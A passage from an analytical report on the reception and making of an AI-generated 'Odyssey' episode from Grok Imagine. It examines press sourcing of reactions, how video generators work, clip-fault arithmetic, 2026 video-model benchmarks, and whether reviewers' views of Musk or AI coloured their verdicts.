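There is reason to doubt this, though, because Ha had already made both the comparison with Musk's earlier videos and the point about the convincing scenes at sea in his TechCrunch review. The Chinese article draws on that review in the sentences before and after, and it names no user who said either thing. The "quite a few" comments may therefore be mostly Ha's opinion, misattributed to users as the story passed from TechCrunch through Sing Tao Daily to the Chinese sites. The same article also says that internet users' verdicts were one-sidedly negative. Both statements could be true if people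 liked the pictures and disliked everything else, but the article doesn't quote anyone who felt that way.

Readers can trace only one favourable post to an account, though Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that there were others. That is probably true, because people who enjoy making AI video follow accounts like Grok Imagine's. Some of them may have just asked for a technical breakdown, which a news story would have little reason to mention.

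### How the makers responded

Users got their breakdown within days. By 28 October, the Grok Imagine account had posted a kind of guide to how the scenes and dialogue were created with Wonder Studios and Dev Walker, according to News.at's *Musks KI-„Odyssee“ sorgt für Spott und Kritik* (2026), a report from the Austrian news agency APA. According to the guide, the team had three to five creative people.

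The makers had offered this guide before anyone criticised the film, so it is hard to read as a reply to the critics. It does show that the company wasn't embarrassed enough to go quiet or withdraw the episode. Its use of the plural "episodes" also suggests that the company still meant to make more.

None of these news reports quotes an answer to the mockery from Musk, Wonder Studios or Walker, and neither SpaceXAI nor the studio responded to Fortune's requests for comment. An answer would have helped with some of the complaints. Walker could have said whether he wanted the solemn style that viewers disliked, or whether he had asked for livelier faces and failed to get them.

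### Views, replies and the missing count

The episode reportedly had 7.6 million views on X by 27 October, four days after its release. That is a large number for a seven-minute film by a small team, but it doesn't measure audience size the way ticket sales do. X counts a view when a post appears on a logged-in user's screen, so one person can be counted several times, and someone who scrolled past counts the same as someone who watched to the end.

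The number also doesn't show whether people liked the episode. Musk shared it with one of the largest followings on X, which would have brought in many people with no interest in Homer or AI video. Sharing the post to mock it also raises the count. The company hasn't released figures for how long people watched, so it's unclear how many finished the episode.

Replies are more informative than view counts because they contain opinions. But people who reply to a post are a small and unusual part of those who see it, and they tend to feel strongly. A joke at a famous man's expense is also more likely to get likes than mild praise for the landscapes. So even the most upvoted reply shows only what appealed to people who were reading the replies.

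Reporters then chose from these replies, and those writing about ridicule needed examples of it. Quiroz-Gutierrez deserves some credit for including a hopeful post. The timing of the posts that reporters linked to is also odd. The number X gives each post contains the time of posting, which shows that MMGeneralists posted the hopeful reply a little over three hours after the release. The critical posts by AxEasy, chicagoborndude, JRGhaddar and WolfgangSmythe all came more than two days later, between late Sunday and Monday morning, Greenwich time.

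Five posts are far too few to show that opinion changed over the weekend. The reporters were writing on Monday and Tuesday and probably chose recent posts. But someone who watched on Sunday night may have come because the film was already a joke, and may have seen it differently from someone who watched on Friday with no warning.

At least one quoted reaction probably wasn't about the episode. Insight presents a post by the director Scott Derrickson as part of the attack on the seven-minute film, but it looks like his July post about Musk's ignorance of cinema. In that post, Derrickson also says that Musk has plainly not read a book since his twenties and has opinions on art that aren't worth hearing. He doesn't mention the film's images, script or voices.

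Several reporters tried to describe the reaction as a whole. *Elon Musk zeigt die miserable KI-Version von Odyssey* (2026), from the German technology site mobiFlip, says commenters all agree that the film is absolute trash, then allows that there are surely a few exceptions. PC Format refers to "most" users, and 凤凰网 calls the criticism one-sided. None of them gives a number. Their agreement makes it likely that hostile replies outnumbered friendly ones, but the reporters were probably all looking at the same few screens of replies, so three reports from three countries aren't three independent samples.

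No systematic count of the replies is known. Someone could make one without much difficulty by collecting all the replies up to a fixed date, removing duplicates and automated accounts, and having two people independently sort the rest by whether they were for or against the film and by what they objected to. The count would show, for instance, whether complaints about the faces were more common than complaints about Musk, which fifteen remarks picked by journalists can't show. It would still cover only the people who replied, so finding out what other viewers thought would require a survey.

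## How the episode was made and which faults that explains

SpaceXAI has published the limits of its video generator in some detail but has disclosed much less about how the *Odyssey* team used it, so outsiders cannot trace a particular fault to its cause with certainty. They can, however, compare each complaint with what the tool could do in October 2026 and ask whether a different prompt, edit or script would have avoided the problem.

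### What the company has disclosed

The Grok Imagine account did not say in its release post which version of the generator was used. It was probably Grok Imagine Video 1.5, which came out in June and got a large update on 31 July. Quiroz-Gutierrez linked to the announcement of that update when describing the tool behind the film. But the company was making the film to showcase its own product, so it could have given the team an unreleased version.

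Loupia described the episode as Grok Imagine footage that Walker and Wonder Studios had edited together, and mentioned 15-second clips. The company's technical documentation still uses the old name xAI and includes *Video Generation*, a guide for programmers last updated on 13 November, which says that a single request produces between 1 and 15 seconds of video, with 8 as the default. *Video Overview*, also from xAI, gave the same maximum in May, so the limit was almost certainly 15 seconds in October too, at least for the public version.

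Version 1.5 can make 1080p video (1,920 by 1,080 pixels) from a text prompt or a starting picture. Adding reference images, which keep a face, costume or place the same across clips, lowers the maximum to 720p, which has fewer than half as many pixels. So a filmmaker who uses reference images to keep Penelope's face the same has to accept a softer picture.

xAI's *Imagine Video 1.5 with References* (2026) announced the July update, which allowed up to seven reference images per request. By mid-November, according to xAI's *Reference-to-Video*, the limit was 14, and users could also set the exact first and last frames of a clip and up to four frames in between. Some of these features may have arrived too late for the episode.

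The generator also produces dialogue, sound effects and background noise in the same pass as the picture, according to xAI's June announcement, *Grok Imagine Video 1.5* (2026). In the November documentation, users can choose up to three preset voices per request, and "trusted partners" can supply their own voice recordings. Wonder Studios would be an obvious candidate for this access, but neither it nor xAI has confirmed this.

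The Grok Imagine account posted its promised guide to the making of the episode, but the press reported little from it beyond the team's size. The coverage leaves out how many clips the team generated and how many it threw away. It also leaves out whether the team used reference images or fixed voices, whether an actor recorded the narration, where the music came from and who wrote the script.

Answers may now be harder to get. In November the company laid off around 60 people, most of the Grok Imagine team, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*.

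### From noise to a clip

Most current video models are diffusion models, which make a video by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. To train one, engineers take real videos with written descriptions, mix noise into them, and adjust the model until it can estimate the way back from the noisy version to the clean one. In a common recipe, each number in the video becomes

noisy value = (1 − t) × clean value + t × noise

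where t runs from 0 (the clean video) to 1 (pure noise). The model receives the noisy values, t and the description, and has to estimate the noise minus the clean value. Suppose that one spot in the picture has a clean value of 0.2 and a noise value of 1.0. Halfway, at t = 0.5, the mixture is 0.6. The correct estimate is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8, and taking away half of that gives 0.2 again.

To make a new clip, the computer starts at t = 1 with random numbers. It converts the user's prompt into numbers too, which steer the model's estimates towards, say, a ship at sea. The first estimates are vague because pure noise is compatible with almost any video. The computer therefore changes the noise only slightly, runs the model again on the result and repeats this, often a few dozen times. Large shapes such as the horizon and the hull settle before fine details such as rigging and eyelashes. To save computing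 time, the model works on a compressed version of the video, which another network expands into full-size frames at the end.

The network that makes the estimates is usually a transformer, the same type used in chatbots. It divides the clip into small blocks, each covering a patch of the picture for a fraction of a second, and compares the blocks with one another. Odysseus's face at the first second and his face at the twelfth can therefore influence each other. In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, the team behind OpenAI's video model said that generating the whole clip at once in this way had largely solved an older problem, in which quality dropped or changed as a video went on. The model typically includes reference images in the same comparison, so it can match a face in the clip to the face in the picture.

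xAI explains that Grok Imagine 1.5, given only a text prompt, first generates a still picture and then animates it. The user never sees that still, but a filmmaker can also make one separately, correct it and submit it as the clip's first frame. That would have been a good way to catch the Viking ships and medieval swords that Alexander found, because such errors are visible in a still before anything is animated.

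Grok Imagine may not work entirely by diffusion. ImagineArt, a company that offers the model to its own customers, describes it in *xAI Grok Video* as autoregressive, meaning it generates a video piece by piece, with each piece depending on the earlier ones. xAI's guides cover what users can request but not the network's design. The design could affect how much a face drifts within a clip, since small errors can build up in an autoregressive system. But with either design, two separate requests share only the model and whatever the user puts into both.

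### From clips to a film

AI filmmakers usually begin with stills, because stills are quick to make and easy to correct. Adobe's *Behind the shorts at the Generative AI Film Festival at MAX 2025* (2025) describes how a team led by King Willonius made the pictures for a short film with one program, changed their style with another and animated them with Google's video model Veo 3.1. The team developed the narration and music alongside the pictures, so that the story and sound could change together. Walker's team may have worked in a similar way, with Grok Imagine supplying the images.

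Filmmakers rarely keep the first result. *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*, an article about an earlier version of Grok Imagine, describes the usual routine as repeatedly changing the prompt, generating again and comparing the results. The Fast edition of version 1.5 helps with this because it makes a six-second clip at 720p in about 25 seconds, according to xAI. At that rate, the 70 clips needed to fill a seven-minute film would take about half an hour to generate, and ten takes of each would take under five hours. People would need far longer to write the prompts, watch the takes and choose between them.

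An editor then trims the clips, puts them in order and adjusts their colours to match. Sound needs separate work because each clip comes with its own audio track. Music generated with each clip would break off at every cut, so editors normally lay one piece over the whole scene. They can add narration at any stage because it doesn't have to match anyone's lip movements.

### How many faulty clips to expect

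The team needed at least 28 clips of 15 seconds to fill seven minutes, and probably more. *Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Is Now Available*, a notice from AdGreetz, which offers the model to its customers, recommends clips of 5 to 8 seconds for the most stable results. At those lengths, the film would need 53 to 84 clips.

If each clip had a 5% chance of a visible fault, independently of the others, the chance that all 28 clips were clean would be 0.95^28, or about 24%. (The 5% is an illustration, not a measurement.) About 76% of such films would therefore contain at least one faulty clip, even though 95% of clips would be fine.

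Discarding bad takes changes this a lot. If the team spots some of the faulty clips and replaces each with a new take until one passes, the share of faulty clips in the finished film is

p × (1 − c) / (1 − p × c)

where p is the chance of a fault and c is the share of faulty clips that the team spots. With p at 5% and c at 90%, the share falls from 5% to about 0.5%.

| Share of faulty clips that the team spots | Films with a fault, 28 clips | Films with a fault, 53 clips |
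|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 93% |
| Half | 52% | 75% |
| 90% | 14% | 24% |

A team that spots 90% of the faults would make about 29 clips on average to get the 28 it needs, which is very little extra generating. If faults were really this rare and random, a careful team could remove nearly all of them in an afternoon.

Walker's team left so many visible faults in the film that the faults probably weren't rare, tended to recur from take to take, or didn't bother anyone enough to try again. The idle oars are probably a recurring fault, since they also appear in the July clip by Heavy Pulp (whom xAI identifies as David Thompson). If the generator gets rowing wrong nine times in ten, a team needs ten takes on average to get a good one. If it gets twenty oars wrong every time, more takes won't help, and the editor has to cut the shot or show the boat from an angle that hides the oars.

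The calculation also treats each clip as right or wrong by itself. Two consecutive clips of Penelope can each be perfect, but the film still has a fault if she looks like a different woman in the second.

### Mouths and faces

The poor lip sync that Wired's reviewer complained of has two plausible causes. The generator may have failed to match the mouths to the speech. In June the company advertised the speech in version 1.5 as "better synced", but only in comparison with its previous model. Or the team may have replaced some of the generated speech with new recordings, which would leave the mouths moving to the old words. The team would have had good reason to do this if it wanted each character to keep the same voice. Re-recording might also explain the many backs of heads that Alexander noticed, since those shots hide the mouths.

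Poor lip sync is mainly a technical fault. The company's demonstrations suggest that version 1.5 could sync lips fairly well in a single clip, but the company chose which clips to show, and syncing is easier for a talking head in a studio than for a man shouting on a beach.

There is better evidence that the still faces reflect a general weakness of AI video. Jenny Krakovsky made *Boss*, a feature-length AI film set in 1960s Liverpool, in 30 days, documenting the work publicly. According to Gregory Agency's *What one filmmaker learned making a feature film with AI* (2026), she needed only a three-line prompt and a sheet of sample pictures to keep the style consistent, but human performance remained one of the technology's biggest gaps. One of her AI singers kept performing a song lifelessly, so Krakovsky filmed herself bouncing around her bedroom, presumably to give the software a livelier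 performance to copy. This is one filmmaker's experience, written up on an agency's blog, but she described almost exactly what Caldon and Alexander disliked in the *Odyssey*.

Krakovsky's story also shows that a filmmaker can do something about it. Grok Imagine's older model can edit videos up to 8.7 seconds long, so Walker's team could in principle have filmed somebody listening and reacting, then used the model to turn that person into a Greek. The result would have been at most 720p and might not have matched the rest of the film.

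Prompts probably contributed too. If a prompt describes Odysseus shouting and banging a table but leaves out the men beside him, the model has no instruction to make them flinch. A sample prompt from xAI for a fashion show specifies where the person on the runway should look and asks for a subtle smile. Somebody has to write such directions for every listener in every clip, so whoever wrote the prompts and chose the takes may share the blame for the listeners who stare into the distance.

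The faces look similar mostly because of how the team directed the model. A video model tends to produce a typical example of whatever the prompt describes, so a team that keeps asking for a bearded Greek warrior will get many versions of the same man. Reference images can prevent this, but the July limit was seven. A scene with three men on a beach would use all seven if each face, each costume and the beach had its own picture. The company also advises users with many references to keep the cast small.

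But the limit was easy to work around, whatever the model's weaknesses. One picture can show both a man and his costume. The director could also have made a character clean-shaven, or the script could have put fewer men on screen.

### What changes from one clip to the next

The Telegraph's reviewer noticed that Penelope's face changes, which is the clearest example of a fault that comes from joining short clips. If two requests describe Penelope only in words, the model generates two different women who fit the description. The shifting regional accents that Alexander heard probably have the same cause, with the model generating a new voice for each clip.

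In July xAI announced a remedy for both, promising that a filmmaker who supplied a picture of the character and a voice reference would get "the same face and the same voice in every scene". The film is hard to reconcile with that promise. Without the production files, we can't tell whether the team didn't use the references, made some of the scenes before the update, or used a feature that worked less well than advertised.

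The abrupt cuts come from both a technical problem and an editing choice. The model generates each clip afresh, so light, weather and colour can change between two clips and make the join noticeable. The Decoder's *xAI updates Grok Imagine to 1.5* reported in the spring that users could stitch several shots into longer scenes with a consistent look, but it relied largely on xAI's own account. JRGhaddar's guess that the cuts reveal the changes of prompt is therefore reasonable, but it won't be right for every cut, because a single prompt can also produce one. For example, a 15-second café scene in xAI's November guide starts with a wide shot and then cuts to a view over a man's shoulder.

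The clip limit doesn't explain how often the film cuts. Alexander complained that shots last no longer than three seconds, but the generator can make clips five times as long. At three seconds a shot, a seven-minute film has 140 shots and 139 cuts, and at each cut something may fail to match. Fast cutting lets an editor keep only the best seconds of each clip, which fits Alexander's suspicion that the makers were hiding mistakes. If they cut for that reason, they removed mistakes within shots but introduced mismatches between them.

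Confused geography also comes largely from joining clips. A film crew on a real beach can turn the camera round and the ships will still be where they were, but when a team generates the opposite view as a new clip, the model has to make up whatever the first clip didn't show. A reference image of the camp sets only one view, which leaves out what is behind the camera.

Grok Imagine's older model can extend a clip from its last frame by 2 to 10 seconds, which would help keep the same place in view. According to the November documentation, the newer version 1.5 doesn't have this feature, so a team using that version would have had to submit the last frame of one clip as the first frame of the next. This method carries over only what is visible in that frame.

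Ordinary directing could have made up for much of this. The episode needed wide shots, a few landmarks, such as a tower or a wrecked ship, and a consistent direction for the sea. Viewers would have had little trouble following the action if it had stayed in three or four places that looked the same each time. The episode moved between camps, battles and home, and the model had to generate another place with each move.

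### Narration and plot

The long narration was a choice, though the tool may have encouraged it. An off-screen narrator is the easiest speaker to put in an AI film because he needs no lip sync and his voice stays the same across mismatched clips. He can also explain what the images leave unclear. A team that had trouble with talking characters would naturally give him more to say. But the episode didn't have to open with the whole background to the Trojan War, and a writer could have cut the narration to two sentences without generating new images.

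The weak plot has a similar explanation. A three-minute argument between Odysseus and Penelope in one room would take at least 12 clips of 15 seconds each, and the faces, voices, furniture and light would have to match in all of them. Three minutes of ships, shouting men and a boy with a sword would take as many clips, but hardly anything would have to match. So a small team with a deadline has a reason to make a montage, the kind of film that Hawking described as alluding to a story without telling it. This is an inference from how the tool works, and neither Walker nor the studio has said that the difficulty of matching clips influenced the script.

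Even so, the generator didn't rule out a proper scene. In the café example in xAI's guide, a couple quarrel because Sam has accepted a job in another city and assumes that Lena will come with him, though he never asked her. In four lines of dialogue, lasting 15 seconds, the viewer learns what each of them wants and why Lena is hurt. The company published this version of the guide three weeks after the episode and had reason to pick a clip that worked, so the example doesn't prove that Walker could have made a good long scene in October. But the quarrel on Ithaca is also about a man leaving home, and four lines like these would have given it more of a story than the two bare positions that Hawking found.

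Other AI filmmakers have treated the story as the harder part of the job. In *Echoes of the Sun*, an account of making a two-part AI short, Faure (2026) wrote that he never doubted AI could generate the images. He worried about whether more than forty shots would hold together as a film, with a structure and some emotional logic. The film began with an idea from the notebook of his co-director, who was also the screenwriter. Faure was describing his own work and had reason to present it well. Still, his production had a screenwriter with a story in mind before anyone generated a shot, and the *Odyssey* team also started with a story, Homer's.

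## What tests of video models show in 2026

Reviewers of the *Odyssey* episode saw one film, made by one team with one generator, so they couldn't tell how much a different generator would have helped. Tests that give many models the same requests can measure that difference.

In these tests, Grok Imagine was a good video model in October 2026 but not the best available. Its rivals also had several of the weaknesses that reviewers noticed in the film, such as poor physics and weak control of emotion. Few of the tests measured whether a video was interesting.

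### How votes become a rating

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, runs a well-known preference test and explains its rules in *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology*. Evaluators see two ten-second clips made from the same prompt, without the models' names, and pick the better one. They can vote only after each clip has played for at least eight seconds. If the clips have sound, the firm asks evaluators to wear headphones and judge the sound too. About one comparison in five is a check with a clear right answer, and the firm discards all votes from any session that fails these checks.

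The firm turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from one-against-one results. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected share of votes for A is

share for A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A computer then searches for the set of ratings that best fits all the votes. Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 votes. Those odds of 1.5 to 1 correspond to a gap of about 70 points. If B also beats C in 60 of 100, A should be about 141 points ahead of C and win 69% of the votes between them. If A wins only 65%, no set of ratings fits all three results exactly, so the computer chooses the set that comes closest.

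Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, so the firm sets Kling 3.0 at 1,000 and rates the other models relative to it. A high rating shows that people preferred a model's clips to other models' clips, though they may not have liked either.

Leaderboards often call these numbers Elo scores, after the chess rating system that uses the same scale. But a traditional Elo system adjusts the ratings after every game, and someone has to choose the size of each adjustment. According to the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025), Elo rankings of AI models depended heavily on such settings, while Bradley–Terry has none for the user to choose.

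### Where Grok Imagine ranked

On 26 October 2026, three days after the episode came out, Grok Imagine Video 1.5 was ninth of 23 models in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, a ranking of models that turn a still picture into video with sound. It had 1,067 points from 3,463 votes. MiniMax H3, from the Chinese company MiniMax, led with 1,140.

The 73-point gap implies that voters should prefer the MiniMax clip to the Grok clip in about 60% of comparisons, using the formula 1 / (1 + 10^(−73/400)). Each rating has a margin of error of 16 or 17 points, so the figure ranges from 56% to 65% at the extremes of both margins.

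At a 60% share, voters would prefer the MiniMax version of about 17 clips in a 28-clip film and the Grok version of the other 11. That would be a noticeable but modest improvement.

On 1 December, Arena (2026), another site that ranks models by blind votes, placed Grok Imagine fifth for making video from text but eleventh for making video from a picture. The picture-based ranking is probably more relevant to the *Odyssey*, because AI filmmakers usually make stills first and then animate them.

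| Model and maker | Artificial Analysis, picture to video with sound, 26 October 2026 | Arena, picture to video, 1 December 2026 | Arena, text to video, 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash (Google) | – | 1,510 (1st) | 1,541 (1st) |
| Kling 4.0 (Kuaishou) | – | 1,498 (2nd) | 1,505 (4th) |
| MiniMax H3 (MiniMax) | 1,140 (1st) | 1,495 (3rd) | 1,456 (11th) |
| Seedance 2.5 (ByteDance) | 1,138 (3rd) | 1,495 (4th) | 1,487 (6th) |
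| Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash (Google) | 1,132 (4th) | 1,488 (5th) | 1,514 (2nd) |
| Wan 3.0 (Alibaba) | 1,127 (5th) | 1,483 (6th) | 1,476 (8th) |
| Grok Imagine Video 1.5 (SpaceXAI) | 1,067 (9th) | 1,453 (11th) | 1,487 (5th) |

The columns have different zero points, so Grok Imagine's score of 1,487 at Arena doesn't mean it did better there than at Artificial Analysis, where it scored 1,067. The order also depends on the task and the voters. MiniMax H3 was first in one ranking and eleventh in another. The December rankings also include newer models. Kling 4.0's full name at Arena includes the date 3 November, so Dev Walker's team almost certainly couldn't have used it for a film released in October.

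Unless the team had an unreleased version of Grok Imagine, it did not make the episode with the best video model of October 2026. Seven models were ahead of the public version by more than the margins of error. Early in the year, Grok Imagine 1.0 debuted at the top of the Artificial Analysis rankings, according to *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator*. By August, version 1.5 was fourth in the picture-to-video ranking with sound, and by late October it was ninth. Much of that fall came from newer competitors such as Wan 3.0 and FLUX 3 Max, which came out in August or later.

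The August rankings suggest that sound was a particular weakness. In Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, Grok Imagine was 80 points behind ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, enough for Seedance to win 61% of votes between the two. In the company's ranking of silent clips that month, the gap was 9 points, practically a tie. Grok Imagine also trailed Gemini Omni Flash and MiniMax H3 by wider margins when the clips had sound. The two rankings used separate sets of votes, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the complaints about stilted delivery and shifting accents.

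Another studio could have afforded a better model. In October a minute of Grok Imagine video cost $15, so seven minutes cost $105, or $1,050 with ten takes of everything. MiniMax H3 cost $4.80 a minute, FLUX 3 Max, second in the ranking, cost $2.55, and Seedance 2.5, in third place, cost $34.12. SpaceXAI was advertising its own generator, so it would not have used another company's.

Some rivals also had features that make longer films easier to produce. Wan 3.0 can generate clips of up to 30 seconds, according to *OmniVChat* (2026). That is twice Grok Imagine's limit, so a seven-minute film would take at least 14 clips instead of 28. Seedance 2.0 generates a series of shots and the cuts between them in a single pass. According to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, this helps keep characters and scenes consistent. Grok Imagine can also generate several shots in one pass, but only within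 its 15-second limit.

### Characters from shot to shot

The Telegraph's reviewer complained that Penelope's face changes between scenes. *PersonaShot* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in August, tests whether characters stay coherent across cuts. The researchers collected about 1,000 sequences from existing videos, averaging 5.3 shots each, and used an AI model to describe them in detail. Video generators then had to make sequences from this material.

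Many of the benchmark's 16 measures correspond closely to what reviewers disliked. They cover whether a face stays the same, whether people and objects stay where they were, whether characters look in the right direction after a cut, and whether the pace of the cutting suits the story. One measure lowers the score for facial movements that are too abrupt or too static, which is close to Caldon's complaint about the characters' faces.

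Good-looking videos still often had continuity errors at the cuts. Characters' physical states reset, their moods changed abruptly, and spatial relations became inconsistent between shots. The systems discussed in *PersonaShot* are largely research projects, though, and commercial generators may do better. *MSVBench*, a benchmark from February 2026, credits OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 3 with "exceptional consistency across complex narratives", but this remark is from a survey of the field and is not a test result.

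Commercial models made mistakes within single clips. In January 2026, The Markup's *How we tested AI generated dance videos* reported on dance clips from Sora 2, Veo 3.1, Kling 2.5 and Hailuo 2.3. In about a third of them, the dancer's appearance changed from frame to frame and movements or limbs were abnormal. This was a significant improvement on the reporters' first tests in late 2024.

A fault rate of one in three would be much harder to manage than the 5% in the earlier example. If a team spotted and replaced 90% of the faulty clips, nearly 5% of the clips in the finished film would still be faulty. With 28 clips per film, about three films in four would contain at least one faulty clip. The real rate for the *Odyssey* was probably lower, because dancing is harder to generate than standing on a beach and the models improved during the year. But a careful team could easily have missed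 a few faults.

### Emotion and lip sync

*EmoTrace-Bench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested in October whether video models can show a requested emotion. The researchers wrote 448 prompts covering eight emotions, including anger, fear and sadness, each in a weak and a strong version. Twelve models produced 5,376 clips. The researchers told Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro which emotion to look for but did not show it the prompts. It scored the clips on whether the emotion was there, how strong it was, and what conveyed it.

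The models showed the right emotion in 49.3% to 87.0% of clips, with Seedance 2.5 and Veo 3.1 in the leading group. They got both the emotion and its intensity right in only 29.9% to 55.1% of clips. When the researchers compared pairs of prompts that differed only in intensity, success fell to between 10.3% and 29.5%.

An actor playing Odysseus has to be annoyed in one shot and furious in another. If a video model barely distinguishes the two, a director can show Odysseus angry but can't show his anger building during a quarrel. This may partly explain why the episode's characters either shout or stare, although the makers could also have chosen those takes.

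The benchmark also gives some support to the idea that the prompts were partly to blame. Models followed prompts that described a character's emotional reaction more reliably than prompts that described only an event or a scene. Adding more emotional cues or more filmmaking terms did not consistently help.

The 87% score does not measure acting, however, because a clip can convey sadness through lighting, colour or music. Some of the prompts asked for scenes with nobody in them, so a gloomy shot of an empty beach could pass.

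Lip sync needs longer tests, because a mouth that matches the speech for ten seconds can drift later. *LPM 1.0*, published in April 2026, includes a conversation benchmark that scores how precisely the lips follow the speech and whether the rhythm and emotion of the voice match the face and body. Most of its recordings last between five seconds and three minutes, and another tenth of the benchmark uses speech, singing and conversation lasting up to an hour. The argument on Ithaca, which the episode never properly staged, would be much closer to these lengths than to ten seconds.

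### Oars, water and other physics

Alexander's row of ships moved forward while the oars stayed still. A model can learn what a rowing ship looks like without learning that the oars push it. Recent tests have found this sort of failure in much stronger models than the ones that drew six-fingered hands.

*Physics Question Scene Graph* (June 2026) scored videos separately for objects, actions and physics, on a scale from 0 to 1. OpenAI's Sora 2 got 0.95 for objects, 0.75 for actions and 0.69 for physics. Google's Veo 3 got 0.98, 0.78 and 0.68. Both models nearly always showed the right objects, but the objects behaved correctly less often. The idle oars fit this pattern, since the ships have oars but the rowing is missing.

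Newer models still have trouble with physics. *PVBench* (2026) tested six of them in October, including Seedance 2.5 and MiniMax H3, on making video from text and from a picture. Seedance 2.5 did best overall. Its highest scores were for matching the request, at 92.2 and 96.8 in the two modes, while its lowest physics scores were 30.0 and 29.0. All the models were weak at collisions, forces and changes of energy, and some that led on visual quality ranked lower on physics.

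Grok Imagine was not one of those six, but it was among the eight models in *RigidBench* (2026), an August test of how solid objects move. No model led on all ten measures, and on seven of them Grok Imagine scored between Kling 3.0 and Seedance 2.0 Fast, so it was not unusually bad at physics compared with its rivals. Another generator might well have got the rowing wrong too.

### How well automatic scores match people's judgments

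Most benchmarks use software to score videos because having people watch thousands of clips is slow and expensive. The software is often another AI model, which can be wrong about what is in a video.

*Physics Question Scene Graph* breaks each request into simple questions about the video, which an AI model or a person can answer, and turns the answers into a score. The researchers measured the correlation between these scores and ratings that people gave directly, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Even when people answered the questions, the correlation was 0.59 for objects, 0.73 for actions and 0.57 for physics. The physics scores therefore account for only about a third of the variation in people's ratings. Such scores can still be useful for comparing averages over hundreds of clips, but they are a poor basis for judging a single shot of a ship.

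The emotion benchmark checked its AI judge, Gemini, more thoroughly. People labelled 1,120 of the clips, from three of the models, and Gemini's judgments broadly agreed with theirs, with small systematic differences on some details. Gemini could favour Veo, which Google also makes and which scored highly, but the researchers also tried another AI judge, and ByteDance's model was also in the top group. Some of the researchers work for the team behind Kling, but they don't seem to have tilted the test towards it, since it did not come first.

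*V2V-Bench* (June 2026) compared human ratings with automatic scores for videos that Grok Imagine and Veo 3.1 had edited according to instructions. Grok did better than Veo on both at preserving the original's structure and content. People rated Veo highly for beauty, smooth motion and image quality, while Grok still scored higher on several automatic measures of appearance. These results come from only four videos, so they can't settle which model's output looks better, but they are a reason not to trust an automatic beauty score by itself.

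Two automatic measures can also rank the same model very differently. In *RigidBench*, Seedance 2.0 Fast kept objects closer to their correct paths than each model from another company in at least 65% of examples. But both versions of Seedance 2.0 scored worse than each of the other models in at least 91% of examples on a measure of how closely the picture matched the real video.

### Plot, pacing and interest

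Preference tests give both models the same prompt to keep the comparison fair, so they don't test the quality of the writing. If the prompt describes a dull scene, both clips will show a dull scene, and one will still win the vote. The votes are therefore a poor measure of story and pacing, which reviewers of the *Odyssey* complained about most.

The clips are also too short for boredom to matter much. Ha lost patience with the episode after a few minutes, but an Artificial Analysis evaluator only has to watch each clip for eight seconds. Some of the firm's prompts test stories with several events, changes of shot and characters who stay the same, but each story has to fit into ten seconds. The *Odyssey* episode is about 42 times as long, and someone could like each of 42 such clips without wanting to watch them in a row.

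Researchers have begun to test longer stories. *StoryEngine* (September 2026) uses 60 stories of ten shots each. Twenty come with a list of ten events that must happen on screen as visible changes, plus six false events from other stories to catch a scorer that reports things that never happened. In another twenty, one character moves back and forth between two places, sometimes with different lighting in each. These stories would detect changes in Penelope's appearance between shots, and the event lists would help measure the missing story that Hawking complained about. But a video could show all ten events without telling a story worth following, since even Odysseus banging a table would count as an event.

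*FilmWorld* (July 2026) tests fidelity to a book with a benchmark of 15 novels at three levels of difficulty. The hardest have many characters, long plots and elaborate invented worlds, much like Homer's epics. Nine automatic measures cover how the film looks, whether it stays consistent and how closely it follows the novel. The Grok episode would presumably lose marks for fidelity because most of its story isn't in the *Odyssey*, and a better video generator wouldn't change that.

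*CineForge* (August 2026) comes closest to testing what the critics were judging. Its benchmark uses 100 long scripts and scores complete episodes on pacing, on how one event causes another and on how the characters develop, with the scoring aligned with human judgments. Like *StoryEngine* and *FilmWorld*, though, it comes from a team that also built a system for making long videos, and developers tend to write tests for the problems they have worked on.

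Companies also test pacing, with the same conflict of interest. In April, *Seedance 2.0* (2026) reported ByteDance's evaluation of its own model, which scored between 2.79 and 4.14 for visual appeal across 30 categories. "Editing rhythm" was among its best, at 4.00. This suggests that the model's cuts look good, which is a lower standard than serving a seven-minute story.

What counts as good editing also depends on a video's purpose. *How Do Professional Editors Evaluate the Editing Quality of AI-Generated Cinematic Video Ads?* (2026) found that cinematic ads use editing techniques that may be less common in films, and argued that ads therefore need their own criteria. Hawking and Alexander both thought the episode resembled a trailer, which is a kind of ad. The episode's fast cutting might have scored better if judged as an ad than as the opening of a series.

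To separate the script's effect on viewers from the generator's, researchers would have to film one script with several generators and several scripts with one generator, then show people the complete films. They could also record when each viewer stopped watching, which comparisons of ten-second clips can't measure.

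## Whether dislike of Musk or of AI shaped the verdicts

Unlike voters in a blind preference test, the reviewers of the *Odyssey* episode knew before watching that AI had generated it and that Elon Musk was behind it. Some plainly disliked one or the other. A defender of the film could therefore object that they were reviewing Musk or AI, and that what was on the screen hardly mattered.

Some writers come close to admitting that dislike of Musk or of AI shaped their verdicts. According to the summary above Schwartz's TechRadar piece, the episode's "ugly origins make it even worse". Taken literally, this means the same seven minutes would have been better if somebody else had made them. Schwartz also contrasts real storytellers with people "pursuing petty bigotries".

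Politics takes up even more of the Gizmodo review. Hawking introduces the film as a bid to save Western civilization from the woke and the feminists, and says it is supposed to prove that Grok can free filmmaking from "the libs". He jokes that his only surprise was that it didn't end with Musk giving a Nazi salute from the window of a Tesla Cybertruck. Caldon opens his review with the stock market, where Chinese AI shares had just lost $480 billion and Google $500 billion.

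Critics are entitled to make such remarks. Musk presented the film as a reply to Nolan's casting, so its politics were part of its purpose, and Schwartz was writing an opinion column. But readers who want to know whether the film is good have to set these remarks aside and consider the rest of the reviews.

### The same film from a stranger

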